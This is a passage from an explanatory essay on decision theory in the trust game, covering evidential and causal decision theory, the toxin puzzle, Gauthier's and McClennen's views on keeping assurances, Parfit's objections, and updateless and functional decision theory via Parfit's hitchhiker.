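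Before the first player moves, the policy-evidential rule favours the second player's plan to repay his trust. But Everitt and colleagues allow an agent to adopt only a plan that it would still want to carry out at each later step, and she would abandon this one once she saw that he had trusted her. Their version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may first look inside the opaque box has the same difficulty. A plan to look and then take only that box, whatever it contains, has an expected payoff of 990,000 under the policy-evidential rule, but an agent who had looked would take both boxes.

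The second mover therefore betrays under both forms of EDT. She would repay only if she kept using the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 after seeing his trust, as an updateless version of EDT does.

The distinction doesn't matter to the first mover, who has only one act to plan. It can matter to someone who moves twice, like Ann in the three-move centipede. She gets 2 if she stops at once. If she continues, she gets 1 if Bob then stops. If Bob continues too, she gets 4 by stopping on her second turn and 3 by continuing again. Suppose Bob is good at predicting Ann's second move, and continues with probability 0.9 if she would continue again and 0.1 if she would stop.

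Under the policy-evidential rule, a plan to continue twice is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, more than the 2 she gets by stopping at once. But if she reached her second turn, she would already have seen Bob continue, so she would stop and take 4 rather than continue and get 3. Continuing once and then stopping is worth only 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so she stops at once.

### Can trusting be evidence about repaying?

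Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma face the same decision, so it is easier to see why one player's choice would be evidence about the other's. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a version in which a prisoner is 80 percent confident that her partner will choose as she does. If she confesses, she gets five years when he confesses too and none when he stays silent, an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 years. If she stays silent, she gets one year when he does the same and eight when he confesses, an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. Under EDT she should stay silent, because the average sentence is shorter.

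Trusting and repaying are different acts in different situations. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes a forgetful player who may face a decision more than once without knowing whether she has faced it before. On its account of EDT, if she changes her choice now, she assumes she makes the same change every time she faces the decision. A player in a trust game can tell the two decisions apart, so she does not have the same reason to assume that changing one choice means changing the other.

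Even exact copies may act differently in the two roles of a trust game. The main example in *Can you control the past?* is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs, so they must do the same thing. In a trust game, the copies receive different inputs, because one is told that it is moving first and the other that its opponent has trusted it. The same program could therefore trust when it moves first and betray when it moves second.

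The roles would matter less if both players wrote instructions for each role before a coin decided who moved first, because both would then face the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for symmetric games like this one, in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players are exact copies who choose the shared strategy that is best for both.

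If both players write "trust, and repay if trusted", each gets 1. A player who changed to "trust, and betray if trusted" would get 2 as second mover. As first mover he would get -1 if the other player had made the same change, which has probability b, and 1 if not, for an average of 1 - 2b. The coin makes the two roles equally likely, so he would get 1.5 - b on average, which is more than 1 only if b is less than one half. But the instructions have to be binding, because a second mover who could reconsider after seeing the trust would betray.

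Without the coin, a common cause would have to affect both trusting and repaying. Meulemans and colleagues mention that agents may be similar because they share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. A community that teaches its members to deal honestly might make them more willing both to trust and to repay. A shared talent for maximising one's own payoff would not have this effect, since it leads a second mover to betray.

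The first mover may also know about the common cause before he chooses. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a fictional gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence that she has the gene. Smoking gives her no further evidence of it, so EDT permits her to smoke. Defenders of EDT call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable desire, or "tickle", that the gene causes.

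Suppose the first mover notices that he feels warmly towards strangers and takes this as a sign that people raised as he was, including the second mover, are generally honest. If the feeling raises his probability of repayment to 0.6 and his choice gives no further evidence about repayment, causal and evidential decision theory both value trusting at 0.2. They disagree only if his choice is evidence of something about her that he couldn't have learned by examining his own feelings.

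Philosophers dispute whether self-knowledge always reconciles the theories. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that critics consider such attempts at reconciliation a failure, though the philosopher Simon Huttegger has more recently tried to do so with a model of how people deliberate.

### Is this only managing the news?

Causal decision theorists object that EDT recommends managing the news. As Gallow describes the complaint in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, EDT favours acts that provide good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, quote David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", an image Stalnaker also used.

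The complaint is stronger against a second mover who writes "repay" on the card. She loses a unit by writing it if the first mover has trusted her and gains nothing if he hasn't, so a friend who knew what he had done would never advise it. A friend who knew what the second mover would do would tell the first mover to trust her if she would repay and to stay out if she wouldn't. Neither act is better for him in both cases, so an evidential first mover isn't giving up a sure gain. The only dispute in his case is whether to use 0.7 or 0.3.

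Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, added a test to deal with Newcomb's problem. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, an act is ratifiable if it is still the best one supposing the agent has chosen it. At 90 percent accuracy, a second mover who has decided to write "repay" thinks it 90 percent likely that the first mover has trusted her. She would then expect 1.8 from writing "betray" instead and only 0.9 from "repay", so repaying fails the test. Betraying passes because, if she has decided to betray, she expects 0.2 from it and 0.1 from repaying.

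Both of the first mover's options pass Jeffrey's test. He puts the chance of repayment at 0.7 if he has decided to trust and at 0.1 if he has decided to stay out, and in either case he is content with his choice. EDT with this test therefore still lets him trust, but it no longer lets the second mover write "repay".

Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of such tests, partly because they sometimes rule out every available act. They agree with Lewis that EDT mismanages the news but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. EDT recommends taking one box because doing so would be good news. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one box, but because it tells the player to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it, including in the predictor's model of her.

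Isaacs and Levinstein therefore propose a different case. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John goes through two rounds in a cell, and his memory is erased after the first. In each round a light flashes, green with 90 percent probability after heads and red with 90 percent probability after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. John now sees red. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is sure that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

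If John doesn't pay, he is 90 percent confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may have already rigged the light he is looking at, so the light is weaker evidence of tails and his confidence that he will be tortured falls below 90 percent. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his money.

The example depends on a disputed view of evidence. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he learns only that at least one of his lights is red. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that, on this view, paying would not give him better news.

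Some consider paying to keep the contents of Newcomb's box hidden less troubling, because the payment prevents a later choice that the player already expects to regret. A second mover who pays for the card can defend her payment in a similar way. She expects to betray the first mover if she sees that he has trusted her, and she thinks a second mover who would do that has probably not won his trust.

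Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whose followers end up with the most utility. By that standard, EDT does better in Newcomb's problem and CDT does better in the parasite case, where avoiding kittens doesn't improve anyone's health. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer. In the ordinary trust game the two theories do equally well, since well-informed followers of either get 0.

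## Keeping an assurance because it was worth giving

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, a second mover needs a bond or some other device before a well-informed first mover will trust her. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen held that a rational person does not need one. She assures him that she will repay, means it, and then repays, because giving and keeping the assurance gets her 1 when she would otherwise have got 0. Most of their critics agree that being such a person would be useful, but deny that repaying is rational once he has trusted her and she could get 2 by not repaying.

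### The toxin puzzle

An example in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows why a sincere assurance is hard to give. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, and she may keep it even if she then decides not to drink.

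She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But she can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking will get her nothing except the illness. If she plans to pass the scan and then change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away her savings if she fails to drink.

Kavka draws two lessons. First, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, not commands that people can give themselves at will, and she has no reason to drink. Second, reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. The million-dollar prize gives her a strong reason to intend to drink, but it doesn't produce the intention, just as a cash prize for believing something wouldn't produce the belief. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*,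 most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to.

The second mover in the trust game is in a similar position, with the first mover in place of the scanner. She would gain from intending to repay, if he could see that intention, but not from repaying. Unlike the billionaire, who doesn't care whether anyone drinks, the first mover loses a unit if she changes her mind. He therefore has to judge both whether she has the intention and whether it will last.

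### Dispositions worth having

Gauthier gives his best-known solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act she expects to serve her best. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. She still cheats anyone she expects to cheat her.

Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are disposed to do. If the first mover can read the second mover, a disposition to repay is worth as much to her as the pill that makes her repay. She therefore does better with the disposition than without it if he reads her correctly more than two thirds of the time.

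Causal decision theory (CDT) also recommends that she acquire the disposition if she can do so before he reads her. Gauthier went further. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* describes him as holding that people should aim to benefit themselves through their dispositions, not their individual acts. On this view, a disposition is rational if having it is best for the person, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Repaying is then rational even though it leaves her one unit worse off.

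The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a country can make a nuclear attack unlikely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. In the 1980s Gauthier concluded that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be rational, even though it would help nobody and worsen the disaster the country had wanted to prevent. He later abandoned this view.

### The farmer who is moving to Florida

The replacement theory comes from Gauthier (1994). *Assure and Threaten* starts from a version of Hume's two farmers in which the one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. He has no feelings for his neighbour either way, so once his neighbour has helped with his harvest, returning the help will only make him worse off.

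The first part of the argument sets out what he needs in order to get help:

1. The farmer does better with help, even if he returns it, than by harvesting alone.
2. His neighbour will help only if he expects the farmer to help him in return. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade him.
3. The farmer can't sincerely say that he will help while believing that he won't.
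4. He is rational and knows it, so he expects to do whatever he will have most reason to do.
5. He can therefore give the assurance only if he will have most reason to return the help when the time comes.

A follower of CDT can accept all five steps and conclude that the farmer harvests alone. Gauthier concludes instead that this follower has misunderstood the farmer's reasons. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim best, counting the benefits of both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A way of deliberating that leads him to keep his word makes the assurance possible, and the assurance gets his harvest in, so this way of deliberating is rational. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it, so returning the help is rational too.

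The farmer couldn't give his assurance sincerely if the weight of his reasons were going to change, because he would foresee the change. This is a problem for an opponent who suggests that the value of the whole plan could count for more when he gives the assurance, and the burden of helping for more when he has to keep it. The opponent might suggest instead that the farmer should make himself irrational by coming to believe falsely that he will have good reason to help.

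Gauthier thinks this second suggestion relies on a bad comparison with belief. A false belief can benefit the person who holds it, but it is still false, because truth doesn't depend on benefit. The opponent assumes that acts have a similarly independent standard, that of having the best consequences from now on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard. If perfectly following one theory leaves an ideal deliberator worse off by her own aim, and another theory avoids this, he prefers the other theory.

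Gauthier therefore thinks that one should form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. If the billionaire would accept a mechanical arrangement, in which the person spends the night strapped to a couch and a tube delivers the toxin in the morning, most people would think a million dollars worth the miserable night and the day's illness. Gauthier argues that it would be better to make up one's mind to drink, which avoids the night on the couch. To opponents who think drinking is mad, he answers that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

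Many remain unconvinced. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational intention does not make the intended act rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that Gauthier's view recommends drinking the toxin, which counts against the view for people who find drinking it absurd.

### Which assurances to keep

The 1994 theory does not require people to keep every assurance. It uses a technical notion, intentional compatibility. A later act is compatible with an earlier one if the person could have done the earlier act while intending to do the later one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a ticket to Boston, since a traveller could have bought the ticket while intending to stay at home. But if a second mover sincerely says that she will repay, betraying is incompatible with what she did, because she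 couldn't have said it sincerely while intending to betray.

When an earlier act restricts a person in this way, Gauthier asks her to compare how her life will go if she takes the best act compatible with that earlier act and how she would expect it to have gone if she had never restricted herself. If keeping to the restriction is at least as good as never having made it, she chooses only among the compatible acts. Otherwise the restriction has proved foolish, and she chooses whatever is best for her now.

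In the standard game, repaying gives the second mover 1, and without giving an assurance she would have had 0, so she should repay. The 2 she could get by betraying isn't part of the comparison. She could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she can't plan to do both.

The test also allows people to break foolish promises. Suppose someone promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, come what may, and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better not to promise, so he may break his word if the acquaintance will hardly mind. A buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 has also made a mistake. But if it is worth $100 to him, he is no worse off than if he had made no offer, and he should pay. Sellers would be foolish to deal with buyers who paid only when they still thought they had got the best possible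 price.

A person applies the test when the time comes to act, so it can require her to keep an assurance she should not have given. If the first mover is only 60 percent accurate, the second mover's expected payoff is 0.6 with a sincere assurance and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 without one, so she should not give it. But if she has given it and he has trusted her, repaying gets her 1, which is more than the 0.8 she would have expected without it, so she should repay.

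### Why failed threats are different

Gauthier gives a farming example for threats too. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The first proposes to stop contributing because he knows the second needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The second threatens to let it fall apart. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, he has no usable lane, which he likes less than maintaining it alone, as he would be doing if he had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat fails the test, so a rational farmer wouldn't do it, and if he knows this he can't sincerely make the threat.

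Keeping an assurance lowers a player's payoff, but she has to do it only after the assurance has worked. She has to carry out a threat, which also lowers her payoff, only when it has failed. On the 1994 theory, a responder in the ultimatum game who gets a low offer despite her threat should therefore accept it, since rejecting it would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat. So the theory gives the same answer as CDT in the ultimatum game but not in the trust game.

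Some assurances fail the test for the same reason as threats. In one example, the first mover gets 9 if he stays out, 10 if he helps and the second mover returns the help, and 0 if he helps and she doesn't return it. She gets 5 if he stays out. If he helps and she returns the help, she gets 8 if she is lucky and 0 if she is unlucky, and her chance of being lucky is 0.8. Always keeping her word is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, more than the 5 she gets if he stays out. But if she turns out to be unlucky, returning the help leaves her worse off than if she had given no assurance, so under the test she need not return it. She can sincerely offer only to return the help if she is lucky. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, less than the 9 he gets by staying out, so he stays out.

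Under Gauthier's earlier theory, she could have given the stronger assurance, because keeping it would have been rational as long as giving it had been a good bet. Updateless theories share this feature, since they evaluate a policy using the beliefs held before any observation. Gauthier dropped his earlier theory because someone whose bet has failed knows something she didn't know when she made it.

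Gauthier lets people adopt general policies, which recovers part of what he lost. If the second mover expects ten such dealings, always keeping her word gains her 3 in about eight of them and loses her 5 in about two, for a net gain of 14. Honouring an unlucky assurance then leaves her better off than if she had never had the policy. A firm's policy of retaliating against rivals who cut prices can be justified in the same way, so the theory permits some threats. It never permits an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. The distinction between assurances and threats is therefore less sharp than it first appears, although Gauthier suspects that threats would have no place among people who were all fully rational.

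### Resolute and sophisticated choice

McClennen reached a similar position by asking how a person should plan a series of choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out, even if she would prefer something else when the time comes.

Suppose the second mover makes her plan before the first mover chooses, and he knows how she plans. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would betray him, so she doesn't consider "repay if trusted" an available plan. She can make it available by posting a bond at cost c. If she is resolute, she adopts the plan and carries it out.

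| How the second mover plans | What she would do after he trusts her | What he does | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, without a bond | Betray | Stays out | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with a bond | Repay | Trusts | 1 - c |
| Resolute | Repay | Trusts | 1 |

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complains that on the standard theory a rule can be no more than a maxim, so it never constrains anyone's choice. People who could all gain from binding rules then have to settle for second best. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, concludes that if resolve is rational, paying for a commitment device may be needlessly roundabout, since only irrationally irresolute people would need one.

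It is hard to explain why the second mover should keep her resolve after the first mover has trusted her. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes two parts of McClennen's answer. First, the earlier self has some control over the later one, because her resolve guides her later choices and shapes her later preferences. Second, the later self has an incentive to cooperate when the resolute plan gives the best result for the person as a whole. In the trust game, the later self does get more if the person is resolute (1) than if she is sophisticated (0). But by the time she chooses, the first mover has already trusted her, so the outcome in which he refuses is no longer possible. A causal decision theorist will say that she should compare the 1 she gets by keeping her resolve with the 2 she gets by abandoning it.

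### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit argued against *Morals by Agreement* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He finished his paper in 1994 without taking Gauthier's latest work into account, so how much of his argument applies to *Assure and Threaten* is a separate question.

In his main example, two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One of them regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is the best disposition he could have. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a useful disposition is always rational, the other man should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

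Gauthier at first accepted this and later revised his view. Parfit considers three versions, and they give different answers in the trust game as well:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Keep the coconut? | Repay after he trusts her? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring it was a reasonable bet | Yes | Yes |
| There is still reason to think that acquiring it made one's life better overall | No, unless the disposition brought large enough benefits earlier | Yes |
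| Having it now is making one's life better | No | No |

Gauthier moved from the version in the first row to the one in the second, which handles the original story because a man about to be blown up can see that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has given him extra years of life, so on the revised view he should still let himself be killed, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach and would free him from the bomber.

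The version in the last row avoids this, but Gauthier could hardly use it to defend promises. Trustworthiness helps the second mover while the first mover is deciding. Once he has trusted her, it lowers her payoff by a unit, and she would do better if she lost it just long enough to betray him.

The changed story also seems to count against the 1994 theory. We can treat ignoring threats as a policy. Without it, the man would already be dead, so he is better off keeping to it and dying now than if he had never adopted it. Gauthier's ban on apocalyptic threats doesn't help, because it excludes only commitments whose harm exceeds all the benefits the policy has brought. Gauthier also can't easily add an exception for disasters, because Parfit stipulates that a disposition with exceptions would have protected the man less well, and points out that similar exceptions for promises would undermine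 trustworthiness.

Parfit allows that the view has some appeal for promises. A second mover who gives up one unit after gaining from the first mover's trust seems far more reasonable than a man who dies for a coconut because ignoring threats once saved his life. But the 1994 test treats them alike, since each is better off than if the commitment had never existed. One could separate them by saying that the second mover owes something to the person who trusted her, but that would be a moral reason, and Gauthier wanted to derive her reasons from her own aim alone.

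### Schelling's robber

In another example, based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats are now useless against him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier replied that the man's mad acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work.

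Parfit therefore supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. *Morals by Agreement* implies that burning them is rational, since it results from a disposition that was good for him to have.

The detailed test in *Assure and Threaten* doesn't have this result. The man could have taken the drug while fully intending to leave his manuscripts alone, so taking it doesn't commit him to burning them. Gauthier's general principle is more open to the objection. Under that principle, a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves a person's aim, and mad deliberation does so for a quarter of an hour. To avoid the objection, Gauthier would have to limit the principle to ways of deliberating that a person could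 adopt and follow by reasoning.

### Is a useful theory a true one?

Gauthier originally argued for his theory from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which the rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent. He said that people who believe his theory do better because others will trust them. On the self-interest theory, it is therefore rational to believe Gauthier's theory, and he inferred from this that his theory was true.

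The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered that the argument fails whether the self-interest theory is true or false. If it is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two contradict each other. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends.

Kagan's dilemma doesn't affect *Assure and Threaten*, which never assumes the self-interest theory. Parfit objects more broadly that the benefits of holding a belief are no evidence that it is true. Gauthier himself had conceded that if a demon rewarded people for false beliefs about rationality, the beliefs would still be false. *Assure and Threaten* also avoids a simple version of this mistake, because its argument concerns the benefits of deliberating in a certain way, not of believing a theory.

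But it still needs the premise that a theory of rationality is defective if people who follow it perfectly do worse by their own aims. Parfit rejects this premise. A demon could reward bad reasoning about evidence, and careful reasoners would then be worse off, but nobody would conclude that they were reasoning badly. He sees no reason to treat practical reasoning differently. This objection applies to the 1994 theory as much as to the earlier one, and the dispute largely depends on it. People who already think that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rewarded for irrationality will side with Parfit.

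Parfit raises a related objection to Gauthier's argument that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. He replies that the policy's success depends on the disposition, not on the acts. The second mover gains the first mover's trust by being disposed to repay, and she gains nothing more by repaying. She can be glad to have the disposition and still regard each repayment as an unwelcome side effect.

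Gauthier would answer that she can't intend to repay if she thinks repaying will be irrational. Parfit grants that this may often be true. In that case, it might be in her interest to believe that repaying is rational. But she can't easily adopt a belief just because it would benefit her, so she faces the toxin puzzle again, with a belief in place of an intention.

### What happens after the trust

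MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises what he calls the reversion problem against both of Gauthier's theories. The second mover's best intention is to repay before the first mover chooses, but to betray once he has trusted her. What she wants has not changed, so the considerations that led her to form the first intention now lead her to replace it. A first mover who foresees this does not trust her.

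The reply from the 1994 theory is that a second mover who intended to change her mind later couldn't have given a sincere assurance, so changing her mind is incompatible with having given it, just as betraying is. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier made a similar reply in correspondence, saying that a person whose commitments reverted wouldn't be deliberating in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees but doubts that anyone could deliberate in a more stable way while her aims stayed the same.

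The answer works only if the second mover chooses a way of deliberating by its effects on her life as a whole and does not reassess it whenever her situation changes. But if the man on the island judges his disposition in the same way, he must die for his coconut. If he may reassess it when he hears the threat, he survives, but then the second mover may also reassess hers once the first mover has trusted her. Gauthier would need a principle that lets the man reassess but not the second mover.

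MacIntosh also objects to how the 1994 theory treats threats. Suppose a country is certain to be attacked, and to lose 100, unless it threatens to retaliate. The threat reduces the chance of an attack to 1 percent, but the country would lose 1,000 if it were attacked and retaliated. Threatening has an expected loss of 10, but the theory rules it out because carrying out the threat would leave the country worse off than never having made it. The country therefore accepts a certain loss of 100 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. MacIntosh sees only a difference of degree between this case and an assurance, since keeping an assurance also means giving up something one could have had. This counts against Gauthier's claim that his way of deliberating serves people's aims best, but not against his verdict on the standard trust game, where the second mover never has to keep an assurance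 that has failed.

MacIntosh's most serious charge is that the theory contradicts itself. A leader who can't rationally form the intention to retaliate could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting revenge, and the intention would then be rational given her new desires. The theory implies both that she should arrange this, because it would make her life go better, and that she shouldn't, because it would produce an intention that the theory rules out. The contradiction is less clear than MacIntosh suggests, because a theory can count an intention as irrational given a person's present desires and still allow her to change those desires so that it becomes rational. But Gauthier would then be recommending something close to rational irrationality, the position that he wrote *Assure and Threaten* to avoid.

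MacIntosh proposes that rational people should change their aims when doing so would serve the aims they already have. The second mover should therefore come to care more about keeping her word than about the extra unit. She then prefers to repay, and the reversion problem disappears because she no longer has any desire that would lead her to betray. Causal decision theorists can accept this result, since for them it is the same as if she had taken a pill that changed her preferences. But the proposal replaces her standard payoffs, and it assumes that people can change what they care about when it would benefit them, which may be no easier than intending to drink the toxin.

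### Plans without regret

Michael Bratman also thinks that plans give people reasons to stick to them, but he disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others, so they benefit from a habit of not reopening settled questions. Bratman limits this defence to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. The defence gives the second mover little reason to keep her assurance, because her problem is small enough to think through completely, and when she does, she sees that she would get 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it.

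Bratman's other main idea is a no-regret condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with cases of temptation. Someone who plans to save for retirement may prefer, each month, to spend the money instead. If she keeps giving in, she will end up poor and wish she had kept to her plan, so she has reason to keep to it now. The condition therefore supports sticking to a plan despite temptation, but it doesn't require anyone to drink the toxin, because a person who has the million and leaves the vial untouched will have nothing to regret the next day.

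This weakens Gauthier's case in one respect, because some of the appeal of resolve comes from examples like saving, and Bratman can account for those without accepting the 1994 theory. But Bratman's condition gives the second mover no reason to repay. If she betrays, she ends up with 2, and since the standard payoffs already include any guilt, she has no cause to wish she had settled for 1. A first mover who knows she plans this way will stay out.

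## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Gauthier and McClennen argued that the second mover should repay because repaying belongs to a plan that was worth adopting. Since 2009, a group of writers mostly outside academic philosophy have defended a simpler rule with much the same result. Under this rule, a player compares whole policies using the beliefs she had before she observed anything, then does what the best policy prescribes, even if she never made a plan beforehand. Their standard example comes from Derek Parfit.

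### Parfit's hitchhiker

A driver stops for a hitchhiker who is dying of thirst in a desert. He is selfish, and will take her to the city only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. She has no money with her, and nobody will make her pay once they arrive. She is selfish too, and would feel no guilt about cheating him, but the driver is extremely good at detecting lies. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a version in which he is right 99 percent of the time and she values her life at $1,000,000.

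This is a trust game with lopsided payoffs. The hitchhiker gets 0 if the driver leaves her, 999,000 if he takes her and she pays, and 1,000,000 if he takes her and she doesn't. If his reading accuracy is a, a policy of paying gets her a ride with probability a, and a policy of refusing gets her one by mistake with probability 1 - a:

- Paying is worth 999,000 × a
- Refusing is worth 1,000,000 × (1 - a)

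Paying is better when the accuracy a is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.5003. At 99 percent accuracy, paying is worth 989,010 and refusing is worth 10,000. The standard trust game requires an accuracy above two thirds because betrayal there doubles the second mover's payoff, while refusing to pay here adds only about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose she has reached the city and is standing at the cash machine. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she asks what each act would cause. Neither act can put her back in the desert, so refusing is better by $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT), applied to this one act, also recommends refusing, because she learns nothing more about the driver from what she does next, like a second mover who has already seen the first mover's trust. A follower of either theory can predict while still in the desert that she will refuse. She therefore can't honestly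 say yes when the driver asks whether she will pay, and 99 times out of 100 he drives off without her.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent and the million is visible. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest this is because dying in a desert is more vivid than finding an empty box, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral, and they distrust intuitions that depend on such details. But if people would pay out of gratitude, the example supports the policy view less than it seems to, because the calculation assumes a hitchhiker who feels no gratitude.

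### How an updateless player decides

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A player who follows it works in three steps:

1. She lists the available policies.
2. She scores each policy by its expected utility, using her prior, which is the set of probabilities she had before observing anything.
3. She finds the act that the best policy assigns to what she has actually observed, and carries it out.

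At the cash machine, the hitchhiker knows that she is in the city, but she uses this fact only in the last step, to find the part of her policy that applies. She doesn't raise the probability of the ride to 1 and score the policies again. The policy of paying still scores 989,010 against 10,000 for refusing, so she pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) lets people respond to what they learn, despite its name. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagined someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that avocado is still the better choice according to her old beliefs. Abram Demski, who works on UDT, replied that the best policy according to those beliefs is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* observes that someone who chooses policies can always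 imitate someone who updates on every observation, but the reverse isn't true.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one part of the policy at a time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A player presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses again after learning that this is her second turn. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If she thinks her other press is red with probability p, the expected payoff is 5p for red and 10(1 - p) for green, so she presses red when p is above two thirds. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

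### Timeless and functional decision theory

The algorithm needs some account of why the driver's judgement should vary with the hitchhiker's policy. Yudkowsky offers one, first in timeless decision theory and later with Soares in functional decision theory (FDT). In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same arithmetic, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They treat a player's decision as the answer to a calculation that an accurate predictor has also worked out. The player should therefore choose the answer that would have the best results, counting its results everywhere that someone runs or predicts the calculation.

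FDT doesn't treat two things as dependent just because they are correlated. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an illness that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Whether someone has the illness doesn't depend on a calculation of what they will decide, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke.

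The driver's judgement depends on what the hitchhiker would decide in the city by following her decision procedure. He may model her reasoning himself, or she may do it for him. According to Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she already has a model of her future decision when he questions her, and her face shows its prediction. In that case, she runs the same procedure twice, first in the desert to predict her decision and then in the city to make it.

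Timeless decision theory lacked UDT's rule of scoring policies by the prior. Its supporters say that the hitchhiker would pay anyway, because if her procedure's answer had been to refuse, she would have died in the desert. But this reasoning requires her to give weight to a situation she knows she isn't in. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli) defines a form of FDT that holds observations fixed, and it takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to pay the driver. So subjunctive dependence doesn't get the hitchhiker rescued unless she also stops updating on what she observes.

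### Causal and evidential forms

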